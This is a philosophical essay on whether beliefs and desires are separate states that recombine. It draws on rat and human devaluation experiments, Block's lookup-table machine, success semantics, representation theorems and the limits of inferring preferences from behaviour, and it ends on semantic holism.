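
1. People and some other animals often act suitably in combinations of circumstance and goal that they have not met before.
2. A system that stores a fixed response for each combination will act suitably in a combination without an entry only by luck.
3. A system that stores its states for circumstances separately from its states for goals, and combines them by a general rule, can act suitably in a new combination if it already has both states.
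4. There are far too many combinations for experience or evolution to have supplied an entry for each.
5. Separate states that combine by general rules therefore explain flexible behaviour better than fixed responses do.

The general rule in premise 3 is essential because separate parts alone don't shorten the list. The controller that ran the ring of lamps from a list also had separate parts to work with, but still needed 1,024 lines. The rule must also suit the environment. If a river with a single bridge divides the town, subtraction will sometimes send the courier into the water. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, accept that a system could in principle use a huge table of responses to every possible combination of inputs, but think the number of entries makes this hopeless in practice. More compact solutions exist because the same structures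 recur, as faces do in both people and fish. They also compare how many connections someone would need to link ten facts about salt. Linking every fact directly to every other takes about 100 connections, while linking all ten to and from a single state for salt takes 20.

Premise 2 is too strong, because a fixed response can spread to similar cases. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a red light may well peck at an orange one, and nobody would explain this by saying it combined a belief with a goal. A better test keeps the surroundings the same and changes only what the animal wants or knows, so that its old response is no longer the right one. An animal that relies on similarity to past cases will then do the wrong thing.

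### Latent learning

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with fourteen junctions, once a day. One group found food at the end every day and another group never did. A third group first found food on the eleventh day. These rats had kept entering blind alleys until then, but a day later they made about as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start, which had taken many days to improve that much. Psychologists call this latent learning, since the rats had evidently learned the layout of the maze while their behaviour gave little sign of it. Their knowledge of the maze contributed little to their behaviour until they also expected food at the end.

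The unfed rats did get something out of the maze. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021) reports that mice that did not need water, and had no obvious reward in the maze, still spent nearly half their time exploring it, and concludes that animals find exploration rewarding in itself. But that kind of reward would strengthen wandering, not a direct run to the end. A more serious worry is that experimenters usually take an unfed rat out of the maze when it reaches the end, and the rat may like being taken out.

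Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze until they reached the place where food would later be, while others explored for just as long but were removed from wherever they happened to be. The rats whose exploration ended at the future food site later learned fastest. But those removed from arbitrary places still learned faster than rats that had not explored at all, and removal can't have taught them where the food would be.

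Menezes and colleagues explain such results with a model that stores knowledge of the maze separately from knowledge of the reward. For each place *x* and each possible move *a*, the agent learns *M*(*x*, *a*, *y*), the number of visits to place *y* it can expect afterwards, with later visits counting for less. It separately learns *R*(*y*), the reward at *y*. The value of a move is then

*Q*(*x*, *a*) = Σ *M*(*x*, *a*, *y*) *R*(*y*),

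where the sum covers all places *y*. Suppose that at some junction, the expected visits to box A are 0.8 after a left turn and 0.1 after a right turn, and that for box B the figures are the other way round. If A contains food worth 5 and B is empty, turning left is worth 4 and turning right is worth 0.5. If someone moves the food to B, the two values change places as soon as the agent updates *R*, and *M* stays as it was.

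In the simulations, agents explored for 50 trials without reward and then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. As in the experiments, they did best if their exploration had ended at the future goal. *M* depends on how the agent has been moving, so it serves some destinations better than others. Rats can also reuse what they have learned about a place, but not equally well for every goal. Sutherland and Linggard repeatedly placed some rats on a platform in the wrong part of a pool. When these rats later had to find a hidden platform somewhere else, they were slower at first than rats that had never been in the pool, but soon overtook them.

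### Making the food unpleasant

Tolman and Honzik gave their rats a goal after the rats had learned the layout. An experimenter can also let an animal learn how to get something and then stop it from wanting it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned an experimental group to avoid the food the lever had produced, and a control group to avoid the other food. When the rats were allowed to press the lever again, now without getting any food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group in both of the study's two experiments.

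The rats were tested without food, so they could not have learned to stop pressing by getting the unpleasant food when they pressed. The control group rules out the possibility that becoming averse to any food makes a rat less active, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats had learned that pressing produced the food while they still liked it, and had then learned to dislike it. They pressed less, as suited the combination of these two things, even though they had never experienced pressing followed by a food they disliked.

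Rescorla tested the same idea with two actions per rat. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how each rat learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. Rescorla then paired one of these foods with illness once. When the rats could later choose between the lever and the chain, with neither producing anything, they did less of the action that had earned that food. A general loss of appetite or energy would have reduced both actions, so each rat must have stored something about which action went with which food.

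Researchers disagree about what a rat has to learn about the food before it changes its behaviour. Balleine and Dickinson had found that rats pressed less for sugar only if they tasted it again after the illness, and proposed that a rat has to taste the sugar to discover that it is now unpleasant. Rescorla's rats changed their behaviour without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. In most of the experiments where rats needed a second taste, they had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the sugar, but Rescorla's apparatus had no panel.

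To test this, they trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. After a single session with sugar as the reward, eight rats immediately received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others, but no less of the first. In another experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that experience of the food's value controls the first action, while a simpler kind of conditioning affects the second, which comes just before the food.

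This makes the devaluation effect a little less impressive, because some of the decline in responding may not involve combining anything with knowledge of the lever, but it also makes the effect better evidence for separate states. A rat may know how to get sugar and have been ill after drinking it, yet keep working for it until it has tasted the sugar again. A similar delay occurs when rats learn to press a lever while hungry and then face it while thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats trained with sugar solution then pressed more than rats trained with dry pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. The rat seems to learn what the lever produces separately from how good the product is when thirsty, and it needs both pieces of knowledge.

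### Habits

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that moderately trained rats work less for a food they no longer want, but after long training they may keep pressing a lever for it. Psychologists call this continued pressing a habit and attribute it to a direct association between the surroundings and the response.

| | Rat still wants the food | Food made unpleasant |
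|---|---|---|
| **After moderate training** | presses | presses much less |
| **After long training, if a habit has formed** | presses | presses |

Someone who saw only the left-hand column could not tell the two rats apart. A habit has a profile too, but its result is the same however much the animal values the food. Long training has made the response quick and easy, but the animal still produces it when its other states make it unsuitable.

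The amount of training does not determine when this happens. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021) found that after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward but licked less and checked for it less often. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions still pressed less if they had just had some.

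Psychologists have found it hard to produce habits in people by training. In a 2009 study of 31 people, Tricomi and colleagues reported that those who had practised pressing keys for snacks for three days kept pressing after they had eaten their fill of one snack, while those with one day's practice pressed less. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show this effect, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed each time. In one of their other tasks, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the wrists, after either 2 or 33 practice trials with each signal. When the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, longer practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

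Two later attempts to replicate Tricomi's result also found no effect of training, but many participants in both the short and the long training groups kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten. The researchers suggested that a single day might be enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think it more likely that these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it immediately, so they may have been saving it for later, or they may have been hoping to do well in the experiment. As in the umbrella example, the researcher sees only one cell of the table and has to guess at the desire.

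They therefore used money. For either one day or three, 107 participants pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which were equally valuable. Participants then read on the screen that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Both groups promptly pressed much less for it, and the difference between the groups was not significant. An analysis sorted participants by how much they had adjusted into a sensitive group of 71 and a less sensitive group of 36, most of whom had still adjusted somewhat. The less sensitive group included 24 of the 55 people with one day's training but only 12 of the 52 with three days'. Participants who rated the devalued item as more unpleasant relative to the other tended to adjust more, though the correlation was modest (0.32).

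The message is the part of the experiment that matters most for the argument about recombination. The keys and pictures were the same as before, and participants received no gold or diamonds to learn from during the test. The one-sentence message changed what a picture was worth to them, and this was enough to change what they did with a key they had pressed many times.

The failures might still have more to do with laboratories than with people. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had people play a game on their own phones whenever they liked, looking for gold that they could exchange for money. The store for the gold was full on the third day for some people and the tenth for others, so opening the game that day cost something and earned nothing. According to their statistical model, openings fell to about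 12 per cent of the previous day's figure after short training, and to 23 and 28 per cent in two groups with longer training. That is evidence of a habit, though a fairly weak one, since all three groups mostly stopped. A separate index of how much each person adjusted averaged almost the same after short and long training (0.47 and 0.45).

Time pressure may reveal habits more clearly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice were more biased towards the practised set when they responded within about a second, but the bias largely disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. Perhaps people do form habits of this sort but usually have time to override them.

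An experimenter can also change what the action does, so that responding now prevents the reward, while keeping the reward just as attractive. This changes what the animal or person should believe about the action, whereas devaluation changes the desire. A habit should resist both changes. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method, too, failed to reveal habits in people. Researchers dispute how much practice, and what conditions, it takes to stop people from acting on new combinations of belief and desire, but these findings don't cast doubt on people's ability to do so.

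### Beliefs that combine and states that do not

If recombination explains flexible behaviour, it is natural to make some capacity for it a condition of being a belief at all. Stephen Stich did so in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). Linguists suppose that a speaker's brain stores rules of grammar, which she uses to understand sentences but could not state. Suppose *r* is one of these rules, and she comes to believe that if *r* is correct, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Her stored rule will not lead her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If she had instead come to believe *r* by reading a linguistics book, she probably would draw that conclusion. Stich's point is that beliefs are inferentially integrated, meaning that nearly any belief can combine with nearly any other to produce new ones, while the stored rule does its work inside one process and is sealed off from the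 rest. He calls such sealed states subdoxastic. (He also thought that people normally have conscious access to their beliefs and not to these states.)

People often believe two things for years without noticing what follows from them, so the condition can't require a belief always to combine with every relevant belief. A state can also be only partly available to combine with others. The rats that had to taste the sugar again already had a state that connected sugar with illness, but it did not affect the action furthest from the food until they tasted the sugar.

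Gareth Evans's *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) contrasts a rat that avoids a food that has made it ill with a man who believes that a substance is poisonous. The man may avoid the substance, but he may also give it to an enemy, or take it himself if he wants to die. Evans thought that the rat's state showed itself only in not eating the food. In devaluation experiments, however, a rat's aversion to a food also affects how much it presses a lever. The rat's state can therefore affect more than one kind of behaviour, though far fewer than the man's belief can.

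Evans's better-known condition, the generality constraint, concerns the parts of a thought. According to *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* they have a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for any other object *b* they can think about. If Anna can think that the kettle is hot and that the garden is wet, she must be able to think that the kettle is wet and that the garden is hot. On this view, she uses two abilities to think that the kettle is hot, one for thinking about the kettle and one for thinking about heat, and she can use either without the other. Stich's condition concerns how whole beliefs combine in inference. Beliefs with no parts in common could in principle satisfy it, as long as the right ones led to others, but each new belief would then need its own arrangements for combining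 with the rest.

Three philosophers have questioned whether all thinking has to meet such a general condition. Peter Carruthers, who argues that honeybees have concepts, thinks Evans asks too much. A bee that can represent nectar in one direction can also represent it in another, and can represent water or pollen there too, even if it can't form many other combinations. He proposes a weaker constraint: each part of a thought must be able to combine with some other parts, but not necessarily all of them.

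Elisabeth Camp holds that a thinker need only be able to entertain many of the thoughts that recombining her abilities would produce, not all of them. But Camp adds the requirement that the thinker can do this when the situation she is thinking about is not in front of her. This matters for flexible behaviour because an animal that could represent any food in any place, but only while looking at it, could not use this ability to plan a journey. Camp has also argued that Evans was wrong to exempt combinations that mix categories, such as the thought that Julius Caesar is a prime number, because we understand that thought well enough to see that it is false.

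Jacob Beck's objection, in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2012), comes from experiments on number. Many animals distinguish quantities by their ratio, so they have trouble telling close quantities apart. A pigeon may be able to represent 40 pecks as fewer than 50, and 38 as fewer than 47, but not 38 as fewer than 40. It can represent each of these numbers and can represent one number as smaller than another, but it cannot form some of the combinations. Beck keeps Evans's constraint as a condition on conceptual thought, and concludes that some of the states animals use to compare and decide are not conceptual.

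Treating recombination as a matter of degree can answer all three. The argument from flexible behaviour does not need every combination to be available. If ten states for circumstances and ten for goals give suitable behaviour in only 60 of the 100 pairings, the system still stores 20 items instead of 60, and can still act suitably in pairings it has never met. But there is then no sharp boundary between beliefs and other states, and any figure for how freely a state combines depends on which other states one counts. It may be more useful to ask which combinations fail. The pigeon's failures depend on the ratio between the numbers, which is evidence about how its brain stores them, and a percentage would not show this.

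### A machine with an answer for everything

So far the alternative to recombination has been a table with gaps. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes a machine whose table has none. He wants to refute a view based on a version of Alan Turing's test, that a machine is intelligent if a judge who converses with it by teletype for an hour can't tell it from a person.

1. The programmers list every string of characters that a judge could type as an opening message in the hour, including nonsense.
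2. For each one they write a single sensible reply. To make this easier, they imitate a definite person, Block's Aunt Bubbles. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she might tell him to ask her nephew, who is a professor.
3. Below each reply they list everything the judge could type next, and again write one reply for each, taking the whole conversation into account.
4. They continue until the hour is up, which makes a vast branching tree.
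5. During the test, the machine finds the judge's message in the tree, prints the stored reply and moves to the branch below it.

The machine does as well as Aunt Bubbles would for the whole hour, yet Block thinks it has the intelligence of a jukebox. He objects that looking up a stored reply is an unintelligent way to work. Objecting only that the machine works differently from people might be prejudice. The machine could not exist, because a keyboard with 50 keys allows about 10¹⁷⁰ different messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But its description contains no contradiction, which is enough to refute a definition of intelligence in terms of the test.

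It also shows that flexible-looking behaviour does not logically require separate states. Aunt Bubbles has a belief about her nephew's profession that combines with whatever the judge asks. The machine has nothing corresponding to that belief, only many separate replies that fit it. Someone watching the two for an hour could not tell them apart, so the opening argument can only be an inference to the best explanation. Something other than the behaviour must make that inference a good one.

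Part of the answer is that a rat learns to use the lever in a few sessions, and the mechanism it uses must be small enough to fit in its brain. Actual bags of tricks are much smaller than Block's machine, and they have gaps. At a public Turing test in 1991, five of ten judges mistook a simple program for a human. The program picked out key words and swapped words such as "you" and "me". When one judge typed a sentence ending in "aren't you?", its rules for swapping pronouns failed and it produced a garbled reply.

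The machine's history also matters. Its replies suit new questions because the programmers worked out in advance what Aunt Bubbles would say, using what they knew about her, her nephew and conversation in general. Recombination still explains why the replies are sensible, but it was the programmers who recombined their own beliefs, before the test, to fill in the tree. One could avoid this conclusion only by supposing that the tree came together by chance, and nobody would explain a rat's behaviour that way. Adams and Dickinson knew that their rats' training had not included pressing a lever for a food the rats disliked.

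Someone who is trying to show that a mind has separable parts can't assume that a person could go on talking after the machine runs out at the end of an hour. Block agrees that there is a difference, because a person with unlimited memory and the right motivation could perhaps go on for ever. But he points out that this idealisation already distinguishes the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation.

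The best evidence comes from changing something inside the system. If Aunt Bubbles forgets that her nephew is a professor, her answers to many questions should change together, including questions nobody has yet asked her. To get the same result in the machine, the programmers would have to find and rewrite an enormous number of replies one by one. If altering a single state changes many responses, each in a way that fits the other states it combines with, then the system is probably using that state in all of them. The rats that tasted the sugar again are a modest example, and researchers who alter intermediate steps inside language models rely on the same reasoning.

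## Working out what a belief is about from its effects with different desires

A state's profile lists its effects, but when we call a state the belief *that it will rain*, we also mention its content, which is what it represents as true. In 1927 Frank Ramsey suggested that we can find the content of some simple beliefs by asking when the actions they cause succeed. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Ramsey's example of a chicken that won't eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if they are poisonous, but if they are not, the chicken misses a meal. Ramsey proposed that any set of actions that is useful if and only if *p* is true might be called a belief that *p*.

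The chicken's single response is enough only because we take for granted that it wants food and doesn't want to be ill. In 1990 J. T. Whyte added the desire to the formula. On his account, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action the belief and desire together cause will fulfil that desire. This theory, called success semantics, explains content partly by how actions turn out, and not just by a state's relations to other states, as conceptual role semantics does.

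Suppose Anna believes that an unlabelled bottle contains water. The last four columns of the table show whether her action would succeed for each liquid the bottle might contain.

| What Anna wants | What she does | Water | Lemonade | Vinegar | Petrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **to put out a small fire** | pours it on the flames | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **to quench her thirst** | drinks it | yes | yes | no | no |
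| **to clean a window** | wipes the glass with it | yes | no | yes | no |

Putting out the fire rules out petrol, quenching the thirst also rules out vinegar, and cleaning the window rules out lemonade. Only water makes all three actions succeed. Each desire adds its own requirements, such as that the liquid be safe to drink or not leave the window sticky, and these drop out when the desire changes. The belief contributes what remains. The chicken's state is harder to pin down. If it only keeps the chicken away from the caterpillars, it could equally well be about their being infectious.

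This account is close to Braithwaite's definition of belief, which includes springs of action, and to the one in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998).

### Obstacles nobody thought of

Anna will stay thirsty if she wrongly believes that the cap pulls off, even though she is right about the water. Simon Blackburn objects, much as Chisholm did to Braithwaite, that there may be any amount of "rubbish in her head" to misdirect what she does. The usual reply, as Nanay explains, is to work out the contents of several beliefs at once. The truth of Anna's beliefs about the water and the cap guarantees that she can drink, and the truth of her beliefs about the water and the fire guarantees that she can put the fire out. The content of the belief about the water is what it adds in each case when the accompanying beliefs are true. This approach applies Lewis's method of defining mental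 terms together to the contents of beliefs.

Robert Brandom raised a harder problem in 1994: an action can fail even if all the beliefs behind it are true. Someone may be right that there are biscuits in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but not get one because the cupboard is locked, a possibility they never considered. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this belief is false if the cupboard is locked. Brandom objected that such a belief saves the theory only by making it trivial. If we add the belief that an action will succeed if the other beliefs are true, then the truth of all the beliefs guarantees success, whatever the other beliefs are about.

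Nanay turns this into a dilemma. If a no-impediment belief is one that people need before they will act, there may be no such belief, because people can act without expecting an obstacle and without believing that there is none, and they often try things that they think might not work. If a no-impediment belief is instead defined as whatever belief would guarantee success, the claim that it guarantees success is true by definition.

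González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, thinks the charge of triviality is too quick, because we could still learn what a belief contributes by comparing different actions. But the comparison may never end. Suppose someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. They might cook pasta in it, which fails if the pasta is rotten, or use it to set a thermometer to 100°C, which fails if the water is too salty. Comparing the two actions eliminates the conditions about pasta and salt, since each affects only one action. But very low air pressure would spoil both, because the water would boil at a much lower temperature. A third action might eliminate the condition about pressure, but a wizard could still cast a spell that thwarted every action the person was disposed to base on the belief. People, and especially animals, have only a limited range of such actions, so some conditions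 may always remain.

Defenders of success semantics have tried three ways round this:

- Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel argue that someone who succeeds in doing something is in a position to know that nothing prevented it, and so implicitly believes this. González de Prado Salas points out that the theory needs a false belief to explain failures, and someone who has failed is in no position to know that there was no obstacle.
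- Blackburn gives up the guarantee. He looks for whatever explains an action's success when it does succeed. But when a bird catches an insect, one explanation may mention the state of the air and another may not, depending on what the explainer is interested in.
- Nanay limits the theory to the states that directly guide a movement, such as a representation of an apple's position, size and weight when someone reaches for it. If this is correct, the person is more likely to succeed, whatever else they believe.

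Nanay argues that the states he has in mind aren't beliefs. People who practise throwing a basketball in goggles that shift everything to the left miss at first when they take the goggles off, although they have no false belief about where the basket is. His version may therefore work for reaching and throwing, but we can't use it to work out the content of Anna's belief about the bottle. González de Prado Salas argues that unforeseen obstacles are a problem even for this version.

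The leftover conditions matter less if we only want to tell beliefs apart. Anna's belief might be identified as "the bottle contains water and no wizard interferes", but the belief that it contains vinegar would include the same extra condition. Subtracting everything the two beliefs share would remove that condition, but it would also remove the condition that there is liquid in the bottle, which is part of what Anna believes. González de Prado Salas makes this objection to a similar method suggested by Brandom.

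### Idle beliefs and basic desires

Some beliefs seem to guide no action. Anna may believe there is ice on a distant planet and never act on that belief. Ramsey did not intend his proposal to cover beliefs that people express in words, but Blackburn wants his account to cover them, so he applies it to parts of beliefs. The part that represents ice also occurs in Anna's beliefs about her freezer and the pavement, where it affects what she does. This answer assumes that the parts of a belief can recombine, as Evans thought they must.

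The theory also uses the content of desires to find the content of beliefs. To say whether drinking from the bottle succeeded, we had to know that Anna wanted to quench her thirst. But if we also define a desire by what would fulfil it when the accompanying beliefs are true, we can't work out the content of either. We would know only that two kinds of state combine to produce actions that fulfil one if the other is true.

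Whyte therefore tried to identify some basic desires without mentioning beliefs. A basic desire is for whatever both ends the desire and makes the person more likely to repeat what they did to get it. A blow to the stomach might stop someone wanting cherries, but it wouldn't encourage them to seek another blow. Someone who wants real cherries may eat imitation ones, be satisfied and buy more, so Whyte added that the outcome must still satisfy the desire however much the person's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming what the person wants. Being able to tell real cherries from imitations is relevant only because the person wants real ones.

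### Different beliefs and desires, same choices

Even if we just want to measure how strongly people believe and desire things, their behaviour often shows only the combined effect of belief and desire. Suppose Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella, and each chooses the option with the higher expected utility.

| | Probability of rain | Cost of getting soaked | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella |
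|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 0.2 | 50 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| **Ben** | 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 |

Anna thinks rain is unlikely but would hate to get wet, whereas Ben expects rain and doesn't much mind getting wet. Both will take any umbrella whose inconvenience to them is less than 10. They will take a folding umbrella with an inconvenience of 4 and leave a golf umbrella with one of 15, so offering them more umbrellas won't reveal how their beliefs and desires differ. A change in belief can also hide a change in desire. If a forecast doubles Anna's probability of rain just as she changes into old clothes that make getting wet half as bad, she will choose as before.

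Other choices can separate the two factors. Ramsey described a way to do this in the 1920s, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Find something whose truth doesn't matter to Anna in itself, such as whether a coin lands heads. Suppose she prefers cake to an apple, but doesn't mind whether she gets cake on heads and an apple on tails or the reverse. If she maximises expected utility, her probability for heads is ½.
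2. Give the apple a utility of 0 and the cake a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a bun and tossing the coin for cake or an apple, the bun has a utility of ½. Further tosses, between the bun and the apple for example, give values such as ¼.
3. Offer her cake if it rains and an apple if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between this and something with a utility of ¼, her probability of rain is ¼.

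According to a representation theorem, we can represent anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions as maximising expected utility. In Leonard Savage's version, the probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once we choose a zero and a unit. Given a full set of preferences, Anna and Ben could no longer look alike, because they would value some bets differently.

The theorems need strong assumptions. Bradley notes in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that Ramsey's method assumes people choose whatever has the best expected consequences. Ramsey considered this a useful approximation that could not fit all the facts. Savage's theorem also requires people to have preferences over every possible act, including acts nobody will ever get to perform.

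The third step also depends on Anna liking cake equally well in rain and sunshine. Suppose she thinks rain has a probability of ½, but a pound is worth twice as much to her when it rains because she will need a taxi. She will pay up to about 67p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. So would someone who thought rain had a probability of ⅔ and valued money equally in any weather. We can't tell from her bets alone which combination of belief and desire she has.

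Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that we might be able to fit a utility function and beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. A representation theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about the world, or that one part of the agent holds the probabilities and another the utilities.

### Fixing one factor to find the other

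Researchers usually assume they know either the beliefs or the desires. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that economists and computer scientists developed separately for using a series of choices to infer what people want. These methods assume that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Even then, several reward functions may explain the same behaviour. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) instead assumes that the reward for a correct answer is known, and infers beliefs from people's choices between two cages.

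Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices reveal a good deal about the world if we know its goals and can vary them. Suppose a robot is pushing a door that sometimes sticks. We could let it choose between two targets, opening the door at most 30 times in 100 pushes or opening it more than 30 times, and set up the task so that its first move shows its choice. A competent robot will choose the target it is more likely to reach. By changing the number 30 and finding where the robot's choice switches, we can estimate how often the door opens.

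In the theorem, *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result. The agent can pursue goals of up to *n* steps, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is ½ and *n* is 101, the error is at most about 0.07 when δ is 0, and at most 0.1 when the agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. If an agent pursues only immediate results, its behaviour gives no information about these probabilities, however well it performs.

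This supports the idea behind success semantics, since varying the desire isolates what the agent has learned. But the experimenter sets the goals and so doesn't have to infer them. The theorem also recovers the real probabilities, because it assumes that the agent is competent in the real world. To recover what the agent believes, including its mistakes, Richens and colleagues have to assume instead that it acts nearly optimally according to its own model.

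### When the way of planning is also unknown

The umbrella example had two unknowns, but we knew how Anna and Ben combined them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) do not assume we know this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases. We observe only the behaviour, π, and want to find *p* and *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

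They prove that every reward function fits any behaviour with some planner, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Take a woman who carries an umbrella whenever the sky is dark. All these descriptions fit:

- She wants to stay dry and plans well.
- She wants to get wet and always does what serves her wishes worst.
- She wants nothing, and would behave like this whatever she wanted.
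- In each situation, she wants for its own sake to do exactly what she does.

Most people would choose the first description, and might defend it as the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. From any correct description, a short program can work out how the woman behaves, and a few more lines turn this into "wants nothing" or "wants to do exactly this". Those two descriptions are therefore always among the simplest. The description on which she wants to get wet takes about as long to write as the one on which she wants to stay dry, since it only reverses the reward and the planner. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the right answer was a single symbol.)

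They also argue that a sensible description of a real person is much more complex than the simplest descriptions, because it must specify exactly how strong each bias is and because people disagree about what is rational. This is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to work out whether the woman wants to get wet or stay dry.

Varying the desire helps only partly. If we know that the woman's wishes have changed and she now behaves differently, we can reject the planner that ignores what she wants. But we still can't reject the reversed description, because we can reverse the new wishes too. To rule it out, we would need to know what she wanted on at least one occasion, or have evidence from inside her head, which the theorem doesn't cover.

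Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. They call these normative assumptions, and think people must already share some, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions on simulated agents moving around a grid: that the agent plans nearly optimally, and that we know its rewards in some of the tasks. In both cases, they also assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. Learning how the agent planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But an exact model of planning that was only slightly wrong worked better than learning, because the neural network that learned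 the planning was too inaccurate.

Their example of a student shows why the assumption about bias matters. She starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights. If we know that people underestimate how long work takes, we will conclude that she wanted to finish on time. If we assume instead that she overvalues immediate rewards, we may conclude that she enjoys writing at night.

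Irrational behaviour is sometimes more informative than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with a large reward and a smaller one that may be worth nothing. A rational agent goes to the large reward either way, so its route doesn't show whether it values the smaller one. A short-sighted agent goes to the smaller reward whenever it has any value, so its route does show this, but only if we know that the agent is short-sighted.

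Another response is to accept the uncertainty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take in new conditions when its behaviour so far only partly reveals its model of the world. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a language model's preferences in a repeated game together with several possible flaws in its decisions, such as repeating earlier moves, looking only one step ahead and occasional lapses. If it is unclear what explains the choices, the estimate of the preferences is uncertain too. But the researchers chose which flaws to include, and a system with a flaw they left out could appear to have preferences it doesn't have.

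## Semantic holism and whether two minds can share a state

Conceptual role semantics, unlike success semantics, explains what a belief is about by the part it plays in the believer's own thinking. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, an attitude has a certain proposition as its content just because it plays a certain role in cognition. On this view, Anna's belief is about rain because black clouds and forecasts lead her to it and it leads her to conclude that the pavement will be wet.

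A conceptual role is a functional role that leaves out causes and effects unrelated to what a thought is about. For example, *Holism* (Block, 1998) mentions a depressing thought that lowers someone's immunity. The resulting illness is an effect of the thought but has nothing to do with its content. What remains is mostly inference, so the theory is also called inferential role semantics. Philosophers apply it to the meanings of sentences as well as to beliefs.

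Suppose Anna and Ben would both say "It's going to rain". Anna concludes that her bus will be late, but Ben, whose town has no buses, does not. If that inference helps determine the content of Anna's belief, Ben's belief has a different content. Semantic holists accept this because they think the content of each state depends on its relations to all, or very many, of the person's other states. Molecularists think that only a few relations matter, such as the one between "bachelor" and "man who has never married". Atomists think that content doesn't depend on relations to other states.

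### The argument for holism

The usual argument runs as follows.

1. The content of a belief depends on its role in the believer's thinking.
2. That role includes relations to other beliefs, such as the inference from rain to wet pavements.
3. No principled line separates the relations that determine content from those that merely reflect what the believer takes to be true.
4. So all of a belief's relations to other beliefs determine its content.
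5. Those beliefs have relations to further beliefs, and the chains eventually reach the whole system.
6. So any difference in belief between two people changes the content of all their beliefs.

The claim that there is no principled line comes from W. V. Quine. A statement is analytic if it is true solely because of its meaning, and synthetic if its truth also depends on how the world is. "Bachelors are unmarried" seems analytic and "bachelors dislike commitment" synthetic, but Quine argued in 1951 that nobody could explain the difference without circularity. Block adds that physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because no definitions in more familiar terms exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives an example of the chains, linking squirrels to Australia in three steps, through animals and koalas.

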